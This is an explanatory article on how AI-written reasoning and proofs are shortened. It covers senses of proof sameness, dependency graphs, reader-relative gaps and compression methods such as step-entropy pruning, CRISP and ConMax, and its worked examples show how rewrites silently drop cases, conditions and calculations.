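# Shortening AI-written reasoning and proofs: how rewrites are checked and what they silently omit

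## What a shortened solution has to preserve

Language models now write a great deal of mathematics and other technical reasoning, much of it longer than readers want. Shortening replaces a piece of reasoning, a solution or a proof (the *original*) with a briefer version (the *rewrite*) that should do the same job. The rewrite may be produced by a model or by a person working with one. It can read well and reach the right answer but still omit a case, condition or computation that the conclusion needs. How much the omission matters depends on who reads the text and for what purpose.

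### The texts, and why people shorten them

A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. It often includes abandoned ideas and repeated checks. A written solution sets out the argument for a reader without these detours. A formal proof states the argument in an artificial language that a computer can check. In *Lean*, one such language, a small core program called the *kernel* checks every inference. A summary reports what a longer text contains and need not argue for any of it. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, depend on summaries for *compaction*, in which the system replaces the agent's working history with a summary and the agent continues from there.

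Even unshortened solutions leave things out. The mathematician W. T. Gowers (2023) compares the justifications in research articles to blueprints, detailed enough to convince experts that a formal proof exists. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that authors often leave gaps on purpose, while refereeing limits the number of certain kinds of gaps. Most ordinary mathematics would therefore break a rule against all omissions.

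The most obvious reason to shorten a solution is to save time and money, because a model generates text piece by piece and each piece takes computing time. Developers also train student models on solutions that a stronger model wrote, and short solutions make cheaper training data and teach the student to be brief.

*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites Terence Tao's observation that agents tend to write much longer proofs than a person would, and rarely find on their own the reorganisation that would make those proofs readable. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found that AI-written formal proofs achieve 31% of the logical compression available, against 73% for proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures are 55% and 86%. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026)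 reports that AI proofs also cite propositions from further back (a mean distance of 111.2, against 86.3 for human proofs) and expects this to make them harder to read. Deleting lines does not by itself fix this. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) warns of a different problem, proofs that are "too slickly written", in which the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy.

Reviewers want short texts because checking takes time. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) argues that referees should not have to clean up unclear AI-generated arguments. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, nine mathematicians wrote up a digested proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Victor Wang, remarks that verification went relatively smoothly because the argument was a few pages long, and that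 people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

However, shortening the proof gains little for reviewers who only want to know what the theorems assert and leave the proofs to the computer, because they can read the statements alone. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found 20.6 megabytes of proof and 55.6 kilobytes of theorem statements in a release of formal proofs by OpenAI, so the statements were about 0.26% of the total.

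### Four senses of "the same"

A small problem makes the differences visible. Find all positive integers n such that n+1 divides n²+1. Here is a complete solution:

1. n²+1 = (n+1)(n−1) + 2.
2. So if n+1 divides n²+1, it also divides 2.
3. Since n is positive, n+1 is at least 2. Hence n+1 = 2 and n = 1.
4. Conversely, n = 1 works: n+1 and n²+1 both equal 2, and 2 divides 2.

The weakest requirement for a rewrite is that it reach the *same answer* as the original. If the original concludes that n = 1, a rewrite consisting only of the line "n = 1" meets this requirement. That is enough for a user who needs the number and has some other reason to trust it.

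Two texts have the *same theorem* if they prove the same statement, possibly by different arguments. For example, a rewrite can argue that for n ≥ 2, the number n²+1 lies strictly between (n−1)(n+1) = n²−1 and n(n+1) = n²+n. Those are neighbouring multiples of n+1, so n+1 cannot divide n²+1. For n = 1, it does divide n²+1. This shorter proof is complete without mentioning the divisors of 2, and a mathematician can still cite the same result.

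A mathematician who wants the method does lose something, because step 1 also works on related problems. For example, if n+1 divides n²+5, the same division shows that n+1 divides 6, so the candidates for n are 1, 2 and 5. A rewrite preserves the *same argument* only if every necessary step of the original appears in it or follows easily from it. A *necessary step* is one without which the conclusion no longer follows for the intended reader. A developer who trains a student model on worked solutions also needs the argument preserved, because the model is meant to reproduce the reasoning as well as the result.

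The strongest sense is the *same record*, in which the rewrite also keeps what the original shows about how the model reached the result, such as failed attempts and doubts. Suppose the model first tried every n up to 20, guessed that 1 was the only solution, and then looked for a proof. The four steps leave all of that out. No mathematician would mind, but an overseer (a person or program that monitors how a model behaves) might well want it. In the unit distance case, Arul Shankar notes in the remarks by Alon and colleagues that the model spent a significant majority of its chain of thought trying to build a counterexample to a conjecture that most experts believed, but a reader could not learn this from the finished proof.

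Each sense includes the weaker ones. "Same argument" is the hardest to define. Straßburger (2006), in *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs*, observes that logic has no satisfactory account of when two proofs use the same argument. One trivial answer is that they do whenever they prove the same formula, and the opposite extreme is that they do only when their texts are identical. In 1971 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed a criterion between these extremes, under which two proofs are the same if removing all auxiliary lemmas from both gives the same result. But Straßburger points out that this can equate a proof that fits on a page with one too large for the universe, and the clever lemmas it removes are what make the short proof short.

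*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) grades how similar two proofs are instead of classing them as the same or different. Its scale runs from identical formal text, through shared premises, to nothing in common but the theorem. Lean can't make these distinctions because it treats any two proofs of a statement as equal. In one test that bears directly on shortening, Nikolaou expands a single step of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes into finer steps. The argument stays the same by any ordinary standard, yet one similarity measure falls from 1 to 0.78 and another to 0.43. The sample is small and Nikolaou alone judged what counts as "the same", but the test shows a real problem. If a measure depends on how finely the steps are divided, a change of detail will register as a change of argument.

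### A solution as a graph

What a comparison of arguments needs is a list of steps together with what each of them rests on. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025), in *DAG-Math*, set this out as a directed acyclic graph, that is, a diagram of points and arrows in which no path of arrows returns to its start. Each point is a conclusion. The arrows into it come from the earlier conclusions that justify it, its parents, and a step may appear only after all its parents have appeared. For the problem above the graph looks like this:

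| Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|
| A. n+1 divides n²+1 | assumption |
| B. n is positive | the problem |
| 1. n²+1 = (n+1)(n−1) + 2 | algebra |
| 2. n+1 divides 2 | A and 1 |
| 3. n = 1 | 2 and B |
| 4. n = 1 works | direct calculation |
| Answer: n = 1 is the only solution | 3 and 4 |

Following the arrows backwards from the answer gives its ancestors, the statements it depends on. Everything else can be deleted without harming the argument. The experiment with n up to 20 would be a dead end in the graph, so a rewriter can delete it, but the solution then no longer records that the experiment was done. Zhang and colleagues call a solution logically closed if every statement except the final one leads to another statement, and they call it perfect reasoning if it also ends in the correct answer.

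The paper's example shows that a final answer can depend on an unremarkable earlier step. The problem is to count the integers k from −300 to 300 for which 2 log(x−1) = log k has exactly one real solution x. Rearranging gives (x−1)² = k, so x = 1 ± √k. The logarithms require x > 1 and k > 0, which rules out 1 − √k and leaves one solution for each positive k, so the answer is 300. One solution in the paper includes the false claim that there are always two values of x, but later corrects it and reaches 300. That claim can be cut safely because the answer doesn't depend on it. Another solution omits the conditions x > 1 and k > 0, concludes that every k gives two values of x, and reaches the answer 0.

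A proof's dependency graph depends on who draws it. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 184 undergraduate proofs with their dependency graphs, and accepts several graphs for one proof because a line like 1+13+5 = 14+5 = 19 can count as one step or two. For school word problems, *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) describes prompting the language model GPT-5 mini to extract a minimal graph of the necessary statements, so what counts as necessary depends on another model. These choices affect any count of steps, including *step coverage*, the share of the original's necessary steps that can be found in the rewrite.

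A shortened proof can be correct and still change the original argument. Cabral and colleagues describe a formal proof in which the system proved a second lemma, as the original did, but then derived the third from the first rather than the second. The proof was valid, but it no longer needed the second lemma, so it reached the same theorem by a different argument.

### Gaps and the reader

The graph records what a step depends on, but not whether a reader can derive the step from it. A *gap* is a stated step that a particular reader cannot derive from what precedes it. The definition has to mention a particular reader. Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* considers definitions that don't. If a gap is any inference without a written formal derivation, almost every published proof is full of gaps. If a gap is only an inference for which no formal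 derivation is possible, a proof could go from the axioms to the prime number theorem in a single line without a gap, since a formal proof of that theorem exists. Requiring the derivation to be "routine" is a compromise, but it fails because nobody has said precisely what routine means. In practice, authors guess what their readers can derive. The programmer Duncan Smith, in *Why are Textbook Proofs so Short?*, lists six ways to use a known fact, from not mentioning it to proving it first, and the choice among them does much to determine the length of a proof.

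If step 1 is cut from the example, the solution opens with the claim that n+1 divides 2. A reader comfortable with polynomial division can restore the missing line in seconds, but a pupil who has never seen the trick won't know where the 2 came from.

Without step 4, the answer is still n = 1, but the text proves only that no other positive integer works, not that 1 does. An expert can check 1 at a glance, so the cut is harmless to them. A student may not notice that the check is missing, and skipping it can give wrong answers in other problems. For example, squaring both sides of √(x+2) = x leads to x = 2 or x = −1, but −1 does not satisfy the original equation.

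Removing the word "positive" from step 3 is the smallest cut and does the most damage. The step then reads "n+1 divides 2, hence n+1 = 2", which is false as an inference about integers. The divisors of 2 are −2, −1, 1 and 2, which give n = −3, −2, 0 and 1. All four values satisfy the original condition, since −2 divides 10, −1 divides 5, 1 divides 1 and 2 divides 2. A reader who has the problem in view can put the condition back, but one who takes the solution as a recipe for integers in general will miss three of the four solutions. The final answer to the stated problem is unchanged, and a step-by-step count still gives four steps out of four.

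A *silent omission* occurs when a rewrite drops a necessary step without indicating that it is gone. The sentence "One checks that n = 1 works" leaves out a calculation, but the reader can see which one is missing. If a solution instead ends at step 3, a student who needed step 4 has no sign that it was cut.

Hamami adopts the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps in proofs. An author may have the missing steps in mind but not state them (an enthymematic gap), may never have verified them (untraversed), or may have in mind a sequence that is not a proof at all (inferential). These gaps can look the same in print, so the page alone is poor evidence of which kind a gap is. A rewrite can be compared with its original, which shows whether a missing step was ever there, but not whether it was right.

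The reader can also be a model. A *judge model* is a language model used to grade or compare texts. A capable one may fill in a missing step as an expert would and report no gap where a student would be stuck. A *process reward model* is trained to score the individual steps of a solution, but it scores only the steps that are written, not those that were deleted.

### How short is short enough

If gaps depend on the reader, so does the minimum a proof must contain. In his contribution to the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Gowers proposes a measure of how difficult a proof is. He calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after the standard measure of how far a computer can compress a string of symbols. It is roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest sequence of hints from which experts could rebuild the proof. Applied to rewriting, it gives a lower limit on length for a reader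 willing to do the rebuilding.

He himself points out that an expert can do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possible sequences, so short hints are worth less than they seem. He therefore suggests measuring something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof given the hints. Going from k bits to k+1 then adds 2ᵏ to the total, so the extra bit helps only if it reduces t by more than 2ᵏ. He acknowledges that this formula still ignores the time it takes to explore the tree of possible hint sequences, but he thinks one can adjust for that too.

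A hint's length can also understate how surprising it is. Gowers imagines a book of hints in which the most useful ones have the shortest codes. His first two hints for the unit distance problem, as Alon and colleagues print them, are "Look for a counterexample" and "Take the best known construction and generalize it." The first might take a single bit, 0 for a counterexample and 1 for a proof. But Gowers argues that it should count for more than one bit, because he, like most people, had thought the conjecture very likely true. The third hint, which Will Sawin suggested, concerns sequences of number fields. It is specialised when read alone but would compress well in context, because number fields are already under discussion by then. Sawin doubted that it would reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise, and Gowers adds that what counts as an exercise is hard to make precise.

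For the problem about n+1, a reader with good school algebra probably needs only the hint "divide n²+1 by n+1 and look at the remainder". By Gowers's measure, that one line could replace the four steps. But readers who don't work through the hint have not seen a proof, and those who do may arrive at a different argument from the original. A sufficient hint therefore preserves at most the theorem.

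## How language models shorten reasoning

Developers who train student models on shortened chains of thought need thousands of rewrites. Nobody reads these one by one, so the system needs a rule for what to cut. Many of these rules use quantities computed by a language model, such as the probability it assigns to each piece of text.

### Tokens, steps and whole texts

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Token-level* methods score each token and delete the low-scoring ones. *Step-level* methods keep, delete or reword one step at a time. In *whole-text rewriting*, a model writes a new version of the entire solution.

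In *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe the general token-level method. The compressor scores each token in a solution and keeps the highest-scoring fraction γ in their original order. One possible score is −log P(token | question and earlier tokens), which is high for tokens a model would not have predicted. Another comes from a small classifier trained to label each token "keep" or "drop". Tang and colleagues report that general-purpose classifiers do well when they keep 50–60% of the tokens, but that accuracy collapses at 20–30%.

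Tang and colleagues treat each formula as a single unit because half a formula is usually useless. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about 30,000 solutions divided into numbered units, and it returned only the numbers of the units to keep, so it could not reword anything. They trained their own compressor on these choices and used its output to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this model used 73% fewer reasoning tokens and its accuracy rose by 0.6%. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) describes a similar procedure in which the model whose reasoning is to be shortened provides the scores.

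A token-level rewrite uses only words from the original, but it can still change the meaning, for example by deleting "not" or "positive".

Step-level methods usually treat a blank line as the boundary between steps. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests the crudest rule, which needs no scores and keeps only the first and last 100 steps of each solution. This deleted about 20% of all tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the remainder averaged 75.19% on three benchmarks, against 73.51% for one trained on the full solutions. Three judge models classified a sample of steps and labelled 54% of those from the deleted middle as deductions, compared with 44% at the start and 31% at the end. Good training data can evidently lack a large part of the argument. However, many of the deleted deductions may belong to abandoned attempts,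 since backtracking was also common in the middle, and Hwang and colleagues did not try to establish which steps were redundant.

Rewriting the whole text gives the model the most freedom. *From Long to Lean* (2025), which rewrites solutions in repeated rounds, includes an example that asks for the sum of the roots of x² − 5x + 5 = 9. The original solution applies the quadratic formula, finds (5 ± √41)/2 and adds the two values to get 5. A rewriter could instead rearrange the equation to x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and get the sum from the coefficient of x. That solution is shorter and reaches the same correct answer, but it replaces the original argument with a different one.

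Two other approaches leave the full text available. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) merges frequent sequences into single tokens, so the model generates fewer tokens for the same words. *LightThinker++* (2026), which is close to compaction, stores each step both in full and as a summary, and the model chooses which version to work from.

### Step entropy

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, delete the steps that the model was most certain about when it wrote them. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every item w in its vocabulary V. The entropy of that distribution measures the model's uncertainty in bits:

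H(tᵢⱼ | cᵢⱼ) = −Σ p(w | cᵢⱼ) log₂ p(w | cᵢⱼ), summed over all w in V

Here tᵢⱼ is the j-th token of step i, and cᵢⱼ is the question plus everything written before that token. The entropy is 0 if one continuation is certain and 1 if two are equally likely. The *step entropy* is the sum over the Mᵢ tokens of the step:

H(Sᵢ | S<ᵢ) = H(tᵢ₁ | cᵢ₁) + … + H(tᵢₘ | cᵢₘ), with m = Mᵢ

Li and colleagues justify the deletion with a bound. Let A be the final answer. The conditional mutual information I(Sᵢ; A | other steps) is the number of bits that step i adds about A for someone who already has all the other steps. The bound is:

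I(Sᵢ; A | other steps) ≤ H(Sᵢ | S<ᵢ)

By definition, the left side equals H(Sᵢ | other steps) − H(Sᵢ | other steps, A). The second term is never negative, so the left side is at most H(Sᵢ | other steps). The other steps include the later steps as well as the earlier ones, and extra knowledge cannot increase entropy on average, so this is at most H(Sᵢ | S<ᵢ). Applying the argument repeatedly shows that any set of steps carries at most the sum of their entropies.

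In the pruning procedure, the model writes a full chain of thought. The system ranks the steps by entropy and replaces the lowest 80% with a visible skip marker. The model then answers using the question and the pruned chain. Li and colleagues chose 80% after a test on 50 problems, in which accuracy held steady up to that point. With random pruning, accuracy began to fall at 40%. When the highest-entropy steps were pruned first, accuracy fell immediately, and beyond 40% it was lower than with no reasoning at all. The low-entropy steps are short on average, so removing 80% of the steps removed only about 40% of the tokens.

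The table gives accuracy in percent before and after pruning, with the saving in tokens in brackets. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 88.17 → 88.17 (30%) | 63.33 → 56.67 (36%) | 35.71 → 35.71 (37%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 84.37 → 82.16 (31%) | 65.52 → 58.62 (44%) | 58.62 → 51.72 (40%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.37 → 91.13 (27%) | 79.31 → 81.48 (45%) | 76.92 → 76.00 (41%) |
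| QwQ-32B | 92.35 → 91.75 (33%) | 79.13 → 74.07 (55%) | 66.67 → 65.52 (43%) |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 7B model's drop in 2024 amounts to two problems. The larger samples are more informative. Accuracy fell from 63.74% to 62.17% on 40,000 problems from one training set and from 48.39% to 47.31% on 90,000 from another, which are small losses for such heavy pruning. But on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, QwQ-32B scored 94.09% with its full reasoning, 93.56% with the pruned version and 93.86% with none. When a model scores about as well without any reasoning, its accuracy is weak evidence of which steps the argument needs.

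Li and colleagues also compared the skip marker with plain deletion and concluded that an explicit signal is critical under heavy pruning. But at 90% pruning, the scores were 70% with the marker and 68% with deletion, a difference of one answer on the same 50 problems. The marker matters more for a human reader because it shows that a step is missing, although not what the step contained.

Li and colleagues then trained the 7B model to write skip markers itself, using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several attempts and the higher-scoring ones are made more likely. A correct answer earned 2 points, and skipping a large share of the steps earned up to 1. With these rewards alone, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.17% to 51.00% and the outputs became longer, which Li and colleagues attribute to large numbers of low-quality skip markers. Penalties for too many markers and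 for long responses brought accuracy back to 85.00% with about a third fewer tokens. None of the rewards depends on whether a reader could reconstruct a skipped step.

### Why a predictable step may still be necessary

The bound concerns information, and a step can be necessary without adding any. In the first line of the earlier example, n²+1 = (n+1)(n−1) + 2, a capable model that has started to divide n²+1 by n+1 can write the rest with almost no uncertainty. The entropy is low because the result follows from what came before, but a pupil who can't do the division still needs to see the line.

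If a model wrote every token of a proof with complete certainty, every step would have zero entropy, and by the bound the whole proof would add no information about the answer. In effect, the bound measures information for a reader who can do any calculation instantly and so needs no proofs. This problem most affects routine computations, because they are both predictable and easy to get wrong by hand.

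The bound is also looser in practice than it looks, because it holds on average over the solutions the model might have written, while the pruning rule uses entropies from a single solution. Li and colleagues propose dividing a step's entropy by its number of tokens, so that long steps don't score high merely for being long, but the bound doesn't cover that version. For example, a step of 200 tokens at 0.1 bits each would score low even though its total entropy is 20 bits.

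*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether the model itself can do without low-entropy steps, using six models from three families. The researchers kept either the lowest-entropy sentences, the highest-entropy ones or a random selection, and had the model answer from what was left. Keeping the highest-entropy sentences, the choice closest to Li and colleagues' rule, did worse than random selection for all six models on both AIME 2025 and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, although some of the differences on the puzzles were tiny. With gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, when at least half of the text was removed, random selection retained 78–90% of the full accuracy and high-entropy selection retained 60–89%.

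Unlike in the earlier experiment, the researchers worked with sentences rather than blocks between blank lines, averaged the entropy over each sentence, and left no skip markers. But a measure that identifies expendable steps should beat random selection here too.

The same study explains why low-entropy tokens can be important in mathematics. When the context calls for a digit, the model has only ten to choose from, so number tokens tend to have low entropy, yet they carry the results of the calculations. In one example, the task is to find the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). The researchers cut the reasoning to a tenth of its length in several ways. When they kept the lowest-entropy tokens but excluded numbers, mostly connecting words and symbols remained, and the model answered 729. When they kept only number tokens, it gave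 the same wrong answer, even though "27" appeared several times in the string. In this example, the model needed both the numbers and the words around them.

### CRISP: searching for the steps the model uses

Entropy describes a step as the model writes it, whereas *CRISP* (Lan, Dai and Li, 2026) measures how much the model uses the step afterwards. It does this with attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Lan, Dai and Li found that when DeepSeek-R1 models write the final answer, their deeper layers attend mostly to the marker that closes the reasoning, and much less to the steps themselves. They infer that the marker's internal state collects the information the answer needs. *CRISP* scores each step by the attention from this marker to the step's tokens, summed over all layers and averaged over the tokens.

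To test the score, they deleted steps and measured the perplexity of the answer, which is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability. Perplexity rose sharply when they deleted the highest-scoring steps, slightly when they deleted the lowest-scoring ones, and by an amount in between when they deleted steps at random.

CRISP then goes through the original in order and builds up a draft. The score and the step's similarity to the end of the draft determine what it may do:

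| Condition | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the last step of the draft is at least 0.7 | merge |
| Otherwise, score in the bottom 20% | prune or rewrite |
| Otherwise, score in the middle | rewrite |
| Otherwise, score in the top 30% | keep or rewrite |

If there is a choice, the search takes the action a with the highest reward:

R(a) = log P(y | x, C + a) − log P(y | x, C) − 0.005 × length of the added text

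Here x is the question, y is the correct answer, C is the draft so far, and C + a is the draft after action a. The first two terms measure how much the action raises the probability of the correct answer, and the third penalizes length. The search is greedy, so it picks the best action at each step and never goes back.

Pruning adds no text, so its reward is zero. Rewriting a low-attention step therefore earns more only if it raises the log-probability of the answer by more than 0.005 per token. Suppose the draft already gives the correct answer a probability of 90%. Raising that to 100% would add only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 to the log-probability, so the method prunes any low-attention step that would take more than 21 tokens to rewrite, regardless of its content. The check that n = 1 works comes at such a point, because the draft has already stated the answer.

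After the search, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, uses the question and the original to turn the draft into a readable solution. Its instructions include "Fill in missing algebraic manipulations and arithmetic calculations", so Lan and colleagues evidently expect the search to remove some. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 84.2% on MATH-500 with this refinement and 70.6% without it. A 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 75.0% with it and 57.6% without it. The refiner repairs broken prose as well as missing calculations, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't show whether a restored calculation matches the one in the original.

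With the full procedure and 2,500 training problems, the 7B student averaged 83.9% on three mathematics benchmarks, up from 83.6% before training, and used 1,235 tokens instead of 2,971. Its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.2% on MATH-500 but rose from 72.5% to 77.5% on AMC23, a small set of competition problems. The 1.5B student's average fell from 73.3% to 71.9%, and it used about half as many tokens as before training.

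CRISP mostly rewrites steps. Its search rewrote 57.2% of them, merged 18.2% and kept only 3.2% unchanged. The number of steps fell by 62.4%, but the average step grew by 22.5%, so the text shrank by a smaller percentage than the number of steps did.

A worked example shows how a necessary calculation can survive by luck. The problem asks for the positive difference between 1/2 + 1/3 and 1/2 × 1/3. The original finds 5/6 and 1/6, subtracts to get 4/6 and simplifies to 2/3, then later repeats all of this as a check. CRISP pruned the subtraction and simplification where they first occurred. The draft still contains them only because the search rewrote the later check instead of deleting it, and the pruning rule does not require a second copy to exist. The refined version spells the calculations out again. It also keeps the phrase "Let me double-check", but follows it only with the remark that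 5/6 is greater than 1/6. The solution is complete, but it is not a full record of the reasoning, because the model had recalculated everything.

### ConMax: rewarding confidence

Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ConMax*, train a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite a whole chain of thought in one go. They define two scores, both computed by a second model that stays unchanged during the training. *Answer confidence* is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, given the question and the rewrite. *Thinking confidence* is the average log-probability per token of the rewrite itself, given the question. The reward is

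R = answer confidence + 1.2 × thinking confidence

The rewriter produces eight candidates for each original, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The second term is meant to prevent strings of disconnected keywords. When Hu and colleagues removed it, the average accuracy of a 7B student fell from 53.5% to 51.4%.

The prompt includes instructions to preserve in-depth reasoning, "Reflective Correction" and "Broad Exploration", and to put quality before length, but neither confidence score measures whether a rewrite contains corrections or alternative approaches. Thinking confidence may even favor removing them, because a sudden doubt or change of method is often harder to predict than a routine line. Li and colleagues use step entropy to delete text that the model can easily predict, whereas Hu and colleagues reward such text.

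Hu and colleagues trained student models of three sizes on about 9,000 solutions and tested them on five benchmarks in mathematics and science. The table gives average accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the average number of tokens the student wrote.

| Student | Trained on originals | Trained on rewrites from the prompt alone | Trained on ConMax rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5 (6,075) | 28.5 (1,111) | 39.2 (4,238) |
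| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2 (8,603) | 38.1 (1,036) | 53.5 (4,906) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1 (6,481) | 43.6 (1,070) | 59.6 (4,593) |

The middle column best shows the effect of instructions, because its rewrites came from a model that had the prompt but no reward training. Students that learned from these rewrites scored lower than the same models had before any training (32.6%, 45.1% and 48.6%). Hu and colleagues say that models given only a prompt often confuse conciseness with simplification.

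The reward training fixed most of the damage without any explicit reward for brevity. Adding one made the results worse. At the larger of two weights, the 7B student's accuracy fell to 50.9% and its outputs grew slightly longer. The better scores from reward training may only mean that the rewriter keeps more text, so they don't show that it now keeps corrections and exploration as instructed.

### What rewriting models are told, and who checks

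Prompts differ in what they require the rewriter to keep. The first of three prompts in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) forbids merging steps or deleting any part of the reasoning, while the third requires only "key info". A prompt in *Zipping the Thought* (2026) instructs the rewriter to remove "minor intermediate values". It also includes the instruction "Do not introduce a new method unless needed to achieve the compression", which allows the rewriter to change the argument to make it shorter.

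For the methods described above, the instructions and the evidence compare as follows:

| Source | What the rewriter must preserve | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, rewriting | "all key facts, numbers, and logical connections" | probability of the answer; student's accuracy and length |
| Lan and colleagues, merging | "all key facts, numbers, and calculations" | the same |
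| Hu and colleagues | deep reasoning, corrections, exploration | probability of the answer and of the rewrite; student's accuracy and length |
| Hwang and colleagues | "all essential reasoning steps and the final conclusion" | student's accuracy |

All three papers assume that the rewriter followed its instructions, and none measures step coverage. Lan and colleagues come closest because they test each action separately, but they test only its effect on the answer.

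Wording such as "key" and "essential" also leaves the hardest decision to the rewriter, which must already be able to tell which steps the argument needs. A rewriter told to keep key facts and numbers can easily miss a short condition such as "n is positive", because the condition contains no number and looks like background.

Methods that only delete steps make it easier to check that the remaining ones are unchanged. In Li and colleagues' pruned chains, every remaining step matches the original word for word, which a simple text comparison can confirm. The comparison can also list exactly what was removed, but it can't show whether any of it was necessary.

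Hwang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to shorten reasoning to about half its length while keeping all essential steps. The models rewrote ten blocks at a time, with three blocks of context on either side. The 32B student model trained on Claude's rewrites averaged 60.08% accuracy, and the one trained on Gemini's averaged 49.55%. A student trained on randomly selected steps reached 70.92%, even though that method made no attempt to keep the essential ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rewriting may disturb the wording and structure of the reasoning, which would lower the student's accuracy even if every step were there. Missing steps would lower it too, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the rewrites kept every essential step.

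## Which steps are lost and why the text still reads well

Measuring length and accuracy doesn't show what kind of step a rewrite has lost. The table below lists seven kinds of omission, each illustrated by a short original and its rewrite.

| What is lost | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A case | x² = xy, so x(x − y) = 0. Hence x = 0 or x = y. | x² = xy, so x = y. |
| A side condition | If −1 < r < 1, then 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). | 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). |
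| A computation | Squares leave remainder 0, 1 or 4 on division by 5, so x² − 5y² is never 2. | A direct check shows that x² − 5y² is never 2. |
| A converse | If n is even, so is n². If n is odd, so is n². Hence n is even exactly when n² is. | If n is even, so is n². Hence n is even exactly when n² is. |
| What a constant depends on | Between −r and r we have x² ≤ C, where C = r² depends on r. | Between −r and r we have x² ≤ C for some constant C. |
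| The hypotheses of a theorem | f(x) = x³ − x − 1 is continuous, f(0) = −1 and f(2) = 5. By the intermediate value theorem, f is 0 somewhere between. | f(0) = −1 and f(2) = 5. By the intermediate value theorem, f is 0 somewhere between. |
| The general argument | Of any three consecutive integers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so their product is a multiple of 6. | 1·2·3 = 6, 2·3·4 = 24 and 3·4·5 = 60, so the product of three consecutive integers is a multiple of 6. |

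Only the first two rewrites are false as they stand. The first fails when x = 0 and y = 1, because x² = xy although x and y differ. In the second, if r = 2, the sum on the left grows without limit while the right-hand side is −1.

Dropping r from the statement about C does no harm until a later step uses that statement. A reader can then take C for a single number that works on every interval, which would falsely imply that x² is bounded on the whole line. Changing the order of "for every" and "there is" causes the same problem. For every integer there is a larger one, but reversing the order gives the false claim that there is an integer larger than every integer.

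The other four rewrites end in true statements, so testing their conclusions on examples does not reveal the missing reasons. Those reasons matter when someone reuses the arguments. If n is a multiple of 4, so is n², but the converse fails for n = 2. The function 1/(x − 1) is never 0, although it is −1 at 0 and 1 at 2, because it is not continuous at 1. And n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 41².

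A missing case can remain for a very long time in a text that people read closely. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which translates Euclid's proofs into formal ones, discusses Proposition 35 of Book III, which states that if two chords AC and BD of a circle cross at E, then AE·EC = BE·ED. Euclid covers the cases where both chords pass through the centre and where neither does, but omits the case where exactly one does. The formal version adds the missing case and marks 17 such gaps in Book III, with the warning that what counts as a gap is subjective.

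### A calculation whose key choice disappears

"A direct check shows" can be a fair abbreviation or a serious loss, depending on what the reader still has to find. Take the claim that x² − 5y² = 2 has no solution in integers. Here is a full proof:

1. Since 5y² is a multiple of 5, x² would have to leave remainder 2 on division by 5.
2. An integer leaves remainder 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its square leaves remainder 0, 1, 4, 4 or 1.
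3. None of these is 2, so there is no solution.

Suppose a rewrite includes the sentence "A direct check modulo 5 shows that there are no solutions." Working modulo 5 means considering only remainders on division by 5. The rewrite omits the calculation of the squares, but the reader knows to square each remainder, and there are only five.

"Reduce modulo a small prime" sounds just as much like an instruction, but it omits the prime needed, 5. A reader who starts with 3 finds no contradiction, because x = y = 1 gives −4, which leaves the same remainder as 2 on division by 3. The same values show that there is no contradiction modulo 2 either.

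Only the prime 5 rules out integer solutions to x² − 5y² = 2. Let p be an odd prime other than 5. Modulo p, the expression x² takes (p + 1)/2 different values, and so does 2 + 5y². That makes p + 1 values in all, but there are only p remainders, so the two expressions must share a value. Some x and y therefore satisfy x² − 5y² = 2 modulo p. A reader who tries the primes 2, 3, 7 and 11 will find a solution modulo each one, just as they would if the equation had integer solutions.

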